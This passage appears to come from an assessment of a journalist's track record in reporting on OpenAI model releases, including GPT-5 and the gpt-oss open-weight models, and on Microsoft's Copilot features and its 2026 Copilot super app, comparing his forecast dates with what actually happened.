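The August report deserves credit, but an assessment of Warren's record should also include the May date. He correctly reported that GPT-5 was part of an effort to simplify and combine OpenAI's models, though this was less of a revelation because Altman had said much the same in February. His best supporting evidence came the day after his July report, when someone found references to GPT-5 in the web version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Warren (2025) followed up on 30 July in *Microsoft is getting ready for GPT-5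 with a new Copilot smart mode*, citing sources who said that Microsoft was testing the mode in both the consumer and business versions of Copilot.

The remaining forecast concerned an open-weight model, which other people can run on their own computers because the company publishes its weights, the numbers it learned during training. In *OpenAI’s open language model is imminent*, Warren (2025) reported on 9 July that OpenAI would release such a model "as soon as next week". His sources described it as "similar to o3 mini", one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and he understood that Azure, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and other large cloud providers would offer it. OpenAI did not reply to his request for comment before publication.

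OpenAI postponed the release within days. Warren reported the delay in The Verge's feed of short posts, quoting Altman's explanation that the company needed time for "additional safety tests". Unlike the Orion denial, Altman's statement supports Warren's report, because a delay implies that a release had been planned. Warren had warned in the original article that OpenAI's dates "often change like the wind", although he expected the model in July if all went well.

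The release came on 5 August, about three weeks after the week Warren had named. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models rather than one. The smaller performed about as well as o3-mini on common tests, as his sources had said, and the larger came close to the stronger o4-mini. Azure, Hugging Face and Amazon's cloud service all offered them.

Warren had argued that an open model could strain Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, since Azure customers might choose a cheaper option or move to a competitor. Amazon's involvement shows that the competition he described was real. Microsoft was also involved, and brought a version of the smaller model to Windows the same day.

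Of these five dates, the two that Warren gave furthest in advance, December for Orion and May for GPT-5, were wrong. Two of the three that he gave within about two weeks of the expected release were right. A reader could reasonably have treated his short-range dates as good information and the others as plans at the time.

### Copilot

Warren's reporting on Copilot is closer to his older work on Windows, in that employees describe unfinished features and the launch shows whether they were right. In September 2024, *Microsoft is turning Copilot into an AI presenter* cited multiple sources on an overhaul of the mobile app that would include a virtual news presenter. Within weeks, Microsoft unveiled the redesign, which included Copilot Daily, a feature that reads out a summary of the news. *How Microsoft is thinking about the future of Copilot and AI hardware* (Warren, 2024) covered the other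 main additions, a voice mode and the ability to interpret what is on a user's screen.

In the July 2025 newsletter with the open-model story, Warren wrote that he hadn't been "hugely impressed" with the AI features in Windows, apart from a better search for files and documents. The same issue covered Microsoft's plan to cut as many as 9,000 jobs, less than two months after it had cut 6,000. Warren worried that this was "the new norm", with layoffs continuing while the company spent more on AI. When an Xbox producer suggested that laid-off colleagues use chatbots to cope with the emotional load, Warren thought the producer probably meant well, but that people who had just lost their jobs didn't want to be reminded of AI. These opinions about products and Microsoft's treatment of its staff don't amount to a position on the wider risks of AI.

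By 2026 Microsoft had accepted some of the criticism of putting Copilot everywhere. Warren reported in *Microsoft starts removing Copilot buttons from Windows 11 apps* that the company was taking "unnecessary" Copilot buttons out of Photos, Snipping Tool, Widgets and Notepad. In Notepad, a "writing tools" menu replaced the button, so Microsoft may have removed the branding more than the AI.

AI also figured in the executive departures that Warren covered that February, since Spencer's successor at Xbox came from CoreAI.

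Fortune (2026), not Warren, broke the news of Microsoft's plan to combine its Copilots in one "super app", citing two unnamed sources on 29 May. The app would include chat, a coding assistant and Autopilot, a feature for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot needs. Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, was leading the project, and Microsoft hoped to launch the app by the end of summer.

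Nadella confirmed the plan on an earnings call in July. The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026) credited The Verge, without naming a reporter, for the details that the app would serve consumers and businesses and launch that year. In August, Fortune (2026) repeated that it had been first with the story and reported that the business version of Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats.

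Microsoft announced the Copilot super app on 25 September. *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) described it as a central place to chat, write code and use Autopilot, much like the app Fortune's sources had outlined in May.
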